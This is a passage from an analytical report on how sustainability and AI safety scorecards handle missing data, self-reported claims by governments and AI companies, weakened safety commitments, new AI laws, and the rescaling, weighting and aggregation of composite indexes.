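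Poverty doesn't fully explain the missing data. WHO's African and South-East Asian regions each had 12 health indicators with over 90 per cent of values missing, the fewest of any region. Europe had 13 and the Western Pacific 16. This may be partly because international surveys concentrate on poorer countries. Bidarbakhtnia, Shayani and Ji, of the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, found that the region's five countries with the highest income per person did worse than the regional average at filling data gaps on more than half of the Goals.

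Bidarbakhtnia and his co-authors found that the large gaps cluster in public safety, governance and human rights, including data on whether people feel safe walking alone, trust public institutions or face discrimination. They conclude, partly from dealing with governments, that some governments have little interest in measuring these things publicly. This is hard to prove for any one country. In the health data, 92 per cent of values are missing for violence by a partner and 98 per cent for violent punishment of children, but these subjects are also hard to ask about and usually require a large survey. Governments that do have the figures sometimes limit their release.

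A formal duty to report can reduce the amount of missing data. Since 2008, governments have agreed to report every year, on a standard form, how well they could handle a health emergency. The indicator based on these reports is missing 29 per cent of its values, even though it has 15 parts. The neighbouring indicator, on drug-resistant infections, has no such reporting arrangement and is missing 79 per cent.

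### Which countries the SDG Index leaves out

SDSN ranks a country only if it has data for at least 80 per cent of the indicators, so a newcomer can lack at most 20 of the 101 global indicators. As an exception, countries that appeared in earlier editions can lack up to 25 per cent. Two countries with the same gaps may therefore be treated differently, with one ranked and the other not. The exception sensibly keeps countries from dropping in and out of the ranking over a few missing figures, but a reader who doesn't know about it might think the unranked country had worse data.

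SDSN does not fill gaps with estimates, apart from a few exceptions that it lists in a codebook. It averages a country's scores on the indicators under each Goal, leaving out any missing indicators, and then averages the 17 Goal scores.

The rules left 24 UN members without a rank in 2026, though their country profiles mark the missing data. SDSN also publishes a simpler "headline" index, which measures progress since 2015 using one indicator per Goal. It leaves out any country that lacks more than two of the 17 indicators, so only 146 countries qualify. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the excluded countries face severe problems or have gone backwards, often because of conflict. The average for the remaining countries therefore probably overstates how well the world is doing.

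Old data can also hide a gap in current data. International figures take time to appear, so a country's score may predate a war that has since wrecked its hospitals and statistical office. SDSN plots scores against conflict deaths and advises caution about the countries with the heaviest recent fighting, but still ranks some of them.

### Silence and bad practice in AI scorecards

Most AI companies have the resources to answer a questionnaire, so lack of capacity is a weaker explanation for their missing data. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on published material, but it also sent 35 questions to nine companies in April 2026. Only five answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous questionnaire.

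The five companies that replied to the survey took the top five places in the index, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Companies with better safety practices may be more willing to describe them. Replying may also raise the grade, because it gives reviewers more evidence to credit and because taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Both are probably true to some extent, and the published grades can't separate them. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so a reply could easily have decided their order.

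The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer has to decide how heavily an undisclosed practice should count. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework. On safety frameworks, the first two got a D- and DeepSeek got an F. The institute explains that all three ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, which suggests that reviewers gave some credit for rules that companies in China have to follow, in effect estimating part of the missing information from where a company operates. DeepSeek's lower grade may rest on other evidence, but readers cannot tell how much of any grade was assumed rather than observed.

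How much a company's silence counts against it depends on what good companies normally publish. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies protect whistleblowers well, and that 40 of those 50 publish a convincing policy. Suppose also that five of the other 50 publish one that looks as good. Only ten of the 55 silent companies, or 18 per cent, protect whistleblowers well, so silence in this case is strong evidence of poor protection.

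A company's silence is weak evidence of how well it protects its model weights, the files a thief could use to run its trained model, because even careful companies keep their security details secret. Suppose 50 of 100 companies protect their weights well, and two of those publish the details while none of the others do. Of the 98 silent companies, 48 protect their weights well. That is 49 per cent, almost the same as the 50 per cent among all companies. Counting silence as failure would penalise nearly every careful company along with the careless ones.

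The Future of Life Institute does not score the second kind of case. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, so the index has no indicator for it and instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is fairer than guessing, but it means that a company's score does not reflect how well it protects its weights.

### How the choice of rule can reverse a ranking

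Suppose a scorecard grades companies in six domains, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, with 4.3 for an A+. Company A scores 3, 3, 2 and 2 in four domains and has no data for the other two. Company B has data for all six and averages 2.1. In the two domains where Company A has no data, the companies that have data average 1.0.

If the scorecard's makers fill each of A's two gaps with a value *f*, A's score is (10 + 2*f*)/6, because its four known grades add up to 10.

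| Rule | Value in each gap | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the gaps | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.10 | A |
| Use the peer mean | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.10 | B |
| Count as zero | 0 | 1.67 | 2.10 | B |

Dropping the gaps gives the same result as filling each one with 2.5, A's average in the domains where it did supply evidence, so it is not a neutral choice. The two companies tie when *f* is 1.3, a D+. Company A therefore deserves to lead only if it would average better than a D+ in the domains where it supplied no evidence, and its peers average a D.

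In the Global Index on Responsible AI, Adeleke and colleagues make the same point about dropping gaps. They prefer to fill them with data from similar countries. They take 15 background indicators, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, from outside sources, and some of these have gaps. They first look for an older figure from the same source. If there isn't one, they generally use the average for countries in the same region and income group, widening the region if the group is empty. They also check that the result is plausible.

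On average these indicators cover 96.4 per cent of the 135 countries, so the method for filling gaps barely affects most countries. The gaps are concentrated in a few places, including Palestine, which lacks eight of the 15 indicators, Kosovo, which lacks seven, and Antigua and Barbuda and Hong Kong, which lack five each. A statistical audit compared the ranking with one that replaced missing values with zeros. Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten places or more, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine by at least four. The audit could not rule out that the filling method, rather than actual conditions, determined the positions of Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda.

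The team treats some gaps differently. One indicator scores a country's system for sharing data between organisations, and a country with no reported system gets zero. If the system exists but the source doesn't say who can use it, the country gets the same score as one where only public bodies can use it. The team reasons that missing documentation should not lower a country's score any further.

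### Choosing a rule and publishing the gaps

Leaving a missing score out of the average is defensible when the reason it is missing is unrelated to how well the country or company would have scored. For example, a testing firm may not have reached a model released last week, or an indicator may not apply, as with marine protection in a landlocked country. It is a poor rule when companies choose what to disclose, because any company could then raise its average by withholding its weakest domain.

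Scoring missing data as zero is right when the scorecard measures disclosure. For example, a company that hasn't published its training data sources should get a zero for that item in a transparency index. A zero is also reasonable for a practice that good companies readily publish, provided that the scorecard's makers announced the rule in advance and gave everyone time to respond. It is too harsh for a country that can't afford a survey, or for anything that careful companies keep secret.

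Peer averages suit large groups of similar members whose data are missing because of limited capacity. They work better for 135 countries than for nine AI companies, where a "peer group" of two or three might include one firm with a large safety team and another with none. They also favour a company that expects to score below its peers, since withholding data would raise its score to their average. If a single filled gap can change a company's rank, the scorecard's makers shouldn't rank it on that basis.

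The remaining option is to leave a subject out of the ranking when too much of its data is missing. Company A has data for four of six domains, or 67 per cent, which would fail both of SDSN's thresholds. But a company could avoid a bad rank by disclosing very little, so the scorecard should still name the company, show the scores it did receive and state that it supplied too little data to be ranked.

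Whichever rule the makers choose, they should publish beside each score the share of evidence available and the range of scores that the gaps allow. Company A's entry might read "2.0, based on four of six domains; possible range 1.67 to 3.1". The low end assumes an F in both missing domains, and the high end assumes an A+ in both. Company B's 2.1 falls inside that range, so readers can see that the order of the two is uncertain. The entry should also mark which values are measured, estimated or old, and give the year of each.

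A scorecard should also give the reason for each gap. Readers should respond differently to "asked and declined", "not yet tested", "does not apply" and "companies keep this confidential", but a blank cell or an F could mean any of them. The Future of Life Institute would need to show which indicators in each domain had no evidence when the reviewers graded it. Scorecard makers should also list the important subjects they could not score for any company, with the security of model weights near the top, so that nobody takes a high grade as a sign that a company's models are hard to steal.

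## Checking what governments and companies report about themselves

A missing figure leaves a blank cell in a table, but a government or company that writes its own report can omit a bad result without leaving a visible gap, because nobody else has decided what the report must contain.

### How a Voluntary National Review is made

A government that wants to present a VNR writes to the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council. It then chooses a ministry or committee to run the review, collects figures from the statistical office and other departments, consults outside groups and drafts the text. In July it presents the result at the High-level Political Forum, a yearly UN meeting in New York. A handbook from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2024) sets out these steps. It encourages countries to report on all 17 goals, cover national priorities in more depth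 and add a statistical annex, but none of this is compulsory. A government can leave out any goal or indicator, or replace an official indicator with one of its own.

Nobody audits the result. According to a note in the United Nations' *Compilation of main messages for the 2025 voluntary national reviews* (2025), the UN reproduces each government's messages as received, apart from editorial adjustments.

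Governments presented 402 reviews between 2016 and 2025, according to Sourek's *Democracy and the 2030 Agenda*, a study for the democracy organisation International IDEA. All but Haiti, Iran, Myanmar and the United States had presented at least one. Governments meant the reviews partly as a way to learn from one another, so it would be unfair to judge them only as audits. But they also agreed in 2015 that the reviews should be rigorous and evidence-based, and researchers have tested them against that standard.

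### What the reviews leave out

Governments adopted the 17 goals as equally important, but they favour some of them in practice. In *Cherry‐picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, Forestier and Kim (2020) analysed the reviews of 19 countries at different income levels. By far the most common priorities were Goal 1, on poverty, and Goal 8, on economic growth. The researchers then looked more closely at Bhutan and Vietnam, where the favoured goals matched long-standing national policies. Those governments seem to have used the SDGs largely to describe what they were already doing. The sample is small, and a goal that a government doesn't call a priority may still appear in its review.

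In a larger study that measured omissions more directly, researchers searched 195 reviews from 2016 to 2020 for 60 health-related SDG indicators, counting an indicator only if the review gave a figure for it. The average review gave figures for 28.7 per cent of them, or about 17. The share rose from 22.3 per cent in the first three years to 37.5 per cent in the last two, after the UN had issued more detailed guidance.

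Some subjects appeared much more often than others. About 71 per cent of the reviews gave figures for maternal mortality and for deaths of children under five, but only 7 per cent gave one for deaths in armed conflict and 8 per cent for sexual violence against minors. About a quarter of the indicators that governments did report did not fully match the official definition. For HIV, for example, some reviews gave the number of people living with the virus instead of the rate of new infections. The number living with HIV can rise because treatment keeps more people alive, so it is a poor guide to whether the virus is spreading.

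Governments can mention every goal in a review and still say little about the difficult parts. Fukuda-Parr, Volchkova and colleagues (2022) examined the 41 full reviews from 2021 in *What are the Voluntary National Reviews (still) not telling us?*, written for the UN's Committee for Development Policy, an expert advisory body. They found that 22 reviews referred to all 17 goals and another ten covered 15 or 16. Coverage of individual targets was less even. Climate action appeared in 39 reviews, and 33 discussed building climate measures into national policy, but only four mentioned phasing out inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies.

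Sourek's study covers all 402 reviews but checks only which of 12 terms related to democracy each one contains. "Civil society" appears in 389 reviews and "corruption" in 346, while "press freedom" appears in 40 and "political representation" in 38. The low counts understate how many reviews discuss these topics, because Sourek searched for exact phrases. No review from 2023 contains the words "political representation", yet many discussed representation in parliament or public life. A mention also doesn't show that a country performs well. Of the five worst countries on International IDEA's corruption measure, Chad and Cambodia discussed corruption as a problem, while Nicaragua and Venezuela did not mention any measures against it.

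Civil society groups have collected cases that such counts miss. *A Decade of Accountability*, by Forus, a network of non-governmental organisations, draws on yearly analyses of 366 reviews from 2016 to 2024. It reports that Colombia announced it would review only Goal 2, on hunger, in 2024. It also reports that only one of the 42 countries reporting in 2021 acknowledged that space for civil society was shrinking, and that none mentioned attacks on human rights defenders. Forus chose its examples to make a case, and its members want a larger role in the process, but anyone can check the examples against the published reviews.

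### Whether priorities and capacity explain the omissions

Governments can have good reasons to report selectively. A country with limited money should concentrate on its worst problems, a landlocked country has little to report about oceans, and a poor country may not have the staff to compile the figures. *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs*, a summary by GlobalGoals, the research project behind Forestier and Kim's study, accepts that setting priorities may be sensible for a single country. The harm comes when most countries choose the same priorities and so neglect the same goals.

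If capacity were the main reason for omissions, richer countries should report more. The health study only partly bears this out.

| Income group | Average share of the 60 health indicators in a review |
|---|---|
| Low | 16.8% |
| Lower-middle | 34.9% |
| Upper-middle | 26.8% |
| High | 21.1% |

The poorest countries report least, as the capacity argument predicts. But high-income countries, which have the best-funded statistical offices, report less than both middle-income groups. Lack of capacity can't explain their omissions, but priorities might. They may regard child malnutrition as a largely solved problem, and they report more on cancer and heart disease.

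The health researchers also see a sign of possible selective reporting in the fact that 67 per cent of their 60 indicators were in Tier I by 2020, but the reviews contained only about 37 per cent of the 60. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an indicator can be in Tier I when barely half the countries produce data. If every Tier I indicator had only that minimum, an average country would have figures for about 34 per cent of the 60, close to what the reviews contained. Many indicators have much better coverage than the minimum, so some selection probably remains, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

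Pandemic preparedness gives a better test. All 196 parties to the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border health threats, report regularly on their readiness, according to Fukuda-Parr and colleagues. Most governments therefore already had figures for target 3.d, on preparing for health emergencies. The 2021 reviews came out a year and a half into the Covid-19 pandemic, when preparedness could hardly have been a low priority, yet only 31 per cent of them explicitly mentioned the target. Some others may have discussed preparedness without naming the target, but missing data and other priorities cannot easily explain so low a figure.

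Countries' differing priorities explain some of the gaps in reporting. Ten of the countries that reported in 2021 were landlocked, which largely explains the low coverage of oceans. Several of the least reported targets concern aid or trade terms for poor countries and don't apply to every country. Priorities explain less about the low coverage of fossil-fuel subsidies, which only four of the 41 countries reported on, though surely more had them.

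A reader of a single review can't tell which explanation applies. Governments could solve much of this problem by adding a table of all the official indicators, with either a figure for each one or a reason for leaving it out. Colombia could still have concentrated on hunger, but the table would have marked the other 16 goals "not reviewed". Outsiders can make a similar table by comparing a review with the UN's global database. If a custodian agency has a recent figure that the government left out, they can ask the government why.

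The UN Committee for Development Policy read the previous year's reviews every year from 2018 to 2022, which was the closest thing to a regular outside check. The committee also urged governments to replace descriptive narratives with evidence-based analysis and to add a way of learning from earlier reviews (UN Committee for Development Policy, 2023). In 2024 it proposed a new approach to the whole review process.

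### What companies can show for their promises

AI companies are just as free to choose what they report. The Future of Life Institute could not verify individual claims even from the five of nine companies that answered the AI Safety Index's 2026 questionnaire. It says it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation.

Mistral, which did not answer and came last, objected to the whole approach in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argues that the index penalises it for publishing its model weights, which lets the businesses that use its models add their own controls. That is a fair point about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since a company can still say how it tests a model before releasing the weights.

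In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check companies' promises against evidence. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording, and searched for anything the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI.

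The highest and lowest scores on the commitments need careful reading. Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92 per cent, and 14 of the 16 got full marks. But eight of the 16 passed because they don't make models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where 11 got zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. The abstract must be right, because with 11 companies at zero and none above two thirds, the average cannot exceed 21 per cent.

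Careful companies also keep security details secret, so a zero on the security questions doesn't prove that a company's security is bad. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three questions, and each question was met by at least one company. Companies therefore seem able to disclose some details without helping a thief.

Scorers disagreed even on simple questions. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and they agreed on 75.6 per cent before the team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random, with the same overall share of yeses, would agree about half the time, so the researchers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as those to "empower" trust and safety teams and to protect children.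 Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though it encrypts messages end to end, which stops anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children in them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The members are mostly large companies that publish a lot, so part of the difference may come from how much they write. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, because they may have planned to do much of this anyway.

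### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks are longer than the White House commitments, and each company writes its own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) assessed 12 of them for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving more credit for firm wording such as "we will" than for "we may consider". They published all 780 scores, with the passages and reasoning behind each one.

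Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
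| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established practices such as internal audit and board risk committees. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for analysing AI risk.

The 54 per cent figure is evidence that companies could promise more, but it probably makes the industry look better than it is. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five with the most capable models. A company with weaker models can make a bold promise because it is less likely to have to keep it. Taking the highest of 12 scores on every criterion also tends to select scores where the scorer was generous. SaferAI, the organisation behind the criteria, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati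 company that came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a framework will naturally fit the criteria better if SaferAI helped to write it.

SaferAI's sample also favours companies that publish nothing. It left out six companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 but had not published one. Scoring them zero would have lowered the median from 18 to 13.5 per cent. Leaving them out meant that Cohere, which published a framework, came last, while Mistral, which did not, got no score.

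The scores also cover only what companies write in their frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies normally publish them. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process but could not check whether the process works, so a good process and a bad one can earn the same credit. For example, a company still gets points for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch any dangerous model.

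### Commitments that weaken between versions

Companies revise their frameworks, and a reader who sees only the latest version can't tell what was removed. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind, and noted a change that Anthropic made as they were finishing their study.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
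| xAI, February to August 2025 | Have outside experts test its safeguards | "May" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications | None |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Named three internal councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" | None |
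| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a danger threshold | Refers to acceleration from "historical rates" | None |
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Pause on its own if it could not meet its safety requirements | Removed | Extensive |

Some of these changes may be harmless. A company can tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public text, or change a threshold that it learned was badly chosen. Without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't tell such changes from weakened commitments. The reasons matter more when a threshold disappears soon after a model exceeds it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, had no such thresholds.

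By mid-2026 the retreat from pausing had spread. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached danger thresholds, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors did. A serious argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company measures its own risk against what others are doing, when one company lowers its standards, the others' standards fall too.

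Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a joint pause by leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China. The institute points out that the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Readers can judge Anthropic's change because the company published its reasons, but the institute recommends that it reinstate the commitment.

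### What moved the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, so its history should show whether self-reporting is improving. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

| Edition | Developers scored | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | 58 |
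| December 2025 | 13, four of them new | Revised | 40 |

The rise in 2024 came with a change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. In 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. Some of the increase therefore reflects companies compiling information for the researchers. That is a real gain in disclosure, but it may be due more to the request than to a change in the companies' habits.

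*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that transparency has declined, and that companies are most secretive about their training data and computing power. But the test also became harder. According to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

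The newcomers can't explain the fall by themselves. The 13 companies averaged 40, for a total of 520 points. If all four newcomers had scored zero, the other nine would have averaged 58, the same as the previous year's average. If the newcomers scored any points, the nine averaged less than that. Some companies also left the index after 2024, which could have pulled the average either way. Meta, which stayed, fell from 60 to 31 according to the website Writing Partners, but that fall combines any change in Meta's conduct with the effect of the stricter questions. The researchers could separate the two by scoring the 2025 evidence against the 2024 indicators for the nine companies that appear in both editions.

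### Turning a claim into evidence

The simplest improvement is to ask fixed questions, so that a company or government can't avoid a subject by choosing another. Each question has to state what counts as an answer. Otherwise, a company that paid a friendly consultant for an afternoon's work could answer yes to "Do outside experts test your models?" The Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire asks companies to disclose any financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency between them and each outside evaluator. A scorecard could also ask how long the testers had, which version of the model they used and whether they could publish an unfavourable result.

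With version histories, scorecard makers can hold a company to what it said earlier. Jamaica shows how this can work for governments. Its first VNR, in 2018, identified six areas where it needed to speed up progress, and its second, in 2022, reported on those six. Forus' *VNRs at the Crossroads* proposes national "commitment trackers" for the same purpose. Scorecard makers can track AI companies without anyone's cooperation by saving a copy of every framework, comparing each new version with the last and listing any "will" that has become a "may". They should then give the company a deadline to explain each change and publish the explanation next to the score, or note there that the company gave none.

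Scorecards should also penalize companies that don't answer. In the AI Safety Index, answering the questionnaire is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. The institute leaves the weighting of indicators within a domain to its reviewers, but if they all counted equally, a company that refused to answer would lose at most 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. A company with something embarrassing to disclose might well prefer that loss. Refusing to answer should therefore never score better than honestly reporting bad practice, except on subjects such as security, where careful companies also stay quiet. Publicity can help too. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, and that most now take part. But xAI did not answer in 2026, after answering before, which shows that the pressure is limited.

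Outside audits are the most thorough check, though their value depends heavily on what the auditor may examine. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues read, Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran every test it promised without examining whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. G42 scored higher on this criterion because it promises yearly external audits and outside advice on its assessments. Before giving credit for an audit, scorers should check who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor could see internal records, and whether outsiders can read the findings.

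VNRs have no comparable check. Forus wants independent peer reviews. Civil society groups already write parallel reports on their governments' claims, but those reports have no formal place in the UN process.

### What the law now requires

Several governments have begun to turn voluntary statements by AI companies into legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can sign the Code of Practice to show that it complies. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the newer state laws.

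| Rule | Main requirement | Outside check or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria | The AI Office receives the framework |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework that also covers internal use of models, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
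| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028 | Independent auditors |

California's law allows fines when a company breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, for example by saying only that it "may" do something, and scorecards should watch for this weakness. The EU's approach leaves less room for weak promises because the Code sets criteria that the framework has to meet. But outside reviewers cannot use a framework that goes only to the AI Office, whereas California's law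 makes the text public.

The federal government has concentrated on access to new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Neither measure requires a company to hire an outside safety auditor. The government would not disclose details of the framework, so the public cannot use its findings (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

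Illinois, the first state to require yearly independent audits, has the strongest of these requirements for now. The Future of Life Institute already gives its reviewers the relevant parts of the EU Code and the three state laws as background for grading. As the laws take effect, scorecards should stop giving large developers credit merely for publishing a framework and reward only what goes beyond the legal minimum. Scorecard makers can also ask companies now whether they will publish their first Illinois audit in full.

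## Combining indicators into one score

A composite index combines indicators that have different units. Life expectancy is measured in years, refusal rates are percentages, and the quality of a whistleblower policy is judged by experts. Statisticians rescale every indicator to a common range, give each one a weight, and aggregate the results into a single number. The reference work on these steps is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes several methods for each step, and the choice of method affects the final score.

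### Rescaling to a common range

The usual method is min-max rescaling, which places each value between a worst and a best bound:

score = 100 × (*value* − *worst*) / (*best* − *worst*)

If the bounds for maternal mortality were 800 and 0 deaths, a country with 200 would score 75, because it is 75% of the way from the worst bound to the best. SDSN uses this formula for the SDG Index and scores values beyond the bounds as 0 or 100.

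The bounds matter as much as the formula. Suppose that ten AI models refuse between 90 and 99 per cent of harmful requests. If the scorecard uses the lowest and highest observed rates as bounds, the worst model scores 0, the best scores 100, and each percentage point of refusals adds about 11 points. With bounds of 0 and 100 per cent, each percentage point adds one point. The indicator therefore has about 11 times as much influence in the first case, with the same weight.

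SDSN sets the best bound at the SDG target where the target states an absolute level, such as zero poverty. Where the target gives no number, it uses universal access or zero deprivation, or a level that science requires, such as zero carbon dioxide emissions. For all other indicators, it uses the average of the five best countries. This last rule is the weakest, because even the five best countries may be doing badly.

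Bounds that depend on the leaders can also move. The UN Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) set the top of the income scale at the highest figure any country had reached since 1980, $108,211 per person. Under such a rule, when the richest country sets a new record, every other country's score falls. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) instead set a fixed ceiling of $75,000, and income above it adds nothing to the score.

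Some scorecards measure the distance to a reference. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* compares a model's safety with that of accessible models available at the time. A good grade means the model seems no riskier than the reference within the tested scope, not that it is free of risk. If the reference models improve, the same grade will mean something different next year.

### Weighting

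The OECD calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones. Most composite indices use equal weights, sometimes because their makers know too little to justify anything else. SDSN chose them for the 17 Goals because experts could not agree, over several rounds of consultation, on which Goals mattered more, and because governments had committed to treating all the Goals equally.

Equal weights at one level usually produce unequal weights at another. Each Goal counts for 1/17 of the SDG Index, or 5.9 per cent, and its indicators share that equally. An indicator in a Goal with four indicators therefore counts for 1.5 per cent, and one in a Goal with ten counts for 0.6 per cent. If every indicator had the same weight instead, the Goals with the most indicators would count for the most.

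Scorecard makers can also set weights by asking experts to divide 100 points among the indicators. The OECD finds that this works for up to about 10 or 12 indicators, after which people lose track and contradict themselves. The Global Index on Responsible AI used this method in its first edition to weight a few broad groups of indicators. It gave 80 points to government action and 20 to action by everyone else, and used the same reasoning to set the weights in its second edition.

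*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why civil society now counts for only 10 per cent: its influence on policy is indirect, and data on it vary more between countries. The second reason is doubtful because, as the OECD points out, weighting by data quality favours whatever is easy to measure.

### Means, minimums and compensation

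Let *s*₁ to *sₙ* be the rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *wₙ* their weights, which add up to 1. The three simplest ways to aggregate them are:

- arithmetic mean: *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*
- geometric mean: *s*₁ to the power *w*₁, times *s*₂ to the power *w*₂, and so on
- minimum: the lowest of the scores

Methods of combining indicators differ in compensation, which is how much a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. The OECD illustrates this with two countries and four equally weighted indicators.

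| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 2.14 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two countries have the same arithmetic mean, although life in them would be very different. The choice of mean also affects how much a country's score rises when it improves an indicator. With the geometric mean, one more point on a weak indicator raises the first country's score by 19 per cent, while one more point on any indicator raises the second's by 4 per cent. With the arithmetic mean, one more point on any indicator would raise either country's score by a quarter of a point.

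The SDG Index uses arithmetic means throughout:

Goal score = average of the Goal's indicator scores

SDG Index = (Goal 1 + Goal 2 + … + Goal 17) / 17

One extra point on any Goal therefore adds about 0.06 to the index. The supplement to *The Unsustainable Development Index*, a 2026 preprint, points out that a point on poverty and a point on climate action have the same effect. A country whose emissions rise can keep the same score by improving its schools.

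SDSN deals with this problem in its dashboards, which colour each Goal green, yellow, orange or red based only on the two indicators where the country does worst. A Goal is green only if both are green and red only if both are red. This stops a country from hiding one serious failure behind ten good results, without letting one bad figure turn a Goal red.

One drawback of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. This was a problem when the auditors of the Global Index on Responsible AI tested a geometric mean, because many countries had scores of zero. They added 50 to every score before taking the mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. With this adjustment, two equally weighted scores of 0 and 50 give 20.7, compared with 0 without it and 25 under an arithmetic mean. How much a zero lowers the result depends largely on the number added.

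Scorecard makers who want no compensation between indicators, but find using the lowest score too crude, can use a voting method. They compare two countries at a time and rank the one that does better on more indicators higher. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so one huge lead can't outweigh several small deficits. But the method sometimes gives no ranking, because the pairwise results can form a loop. In an example that the OECD takes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century scholar of voting, A beats B on 33 of 60 indicators, B beats C on 42, and C beats A on 35.

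### Why the Human Development Index changed its mean

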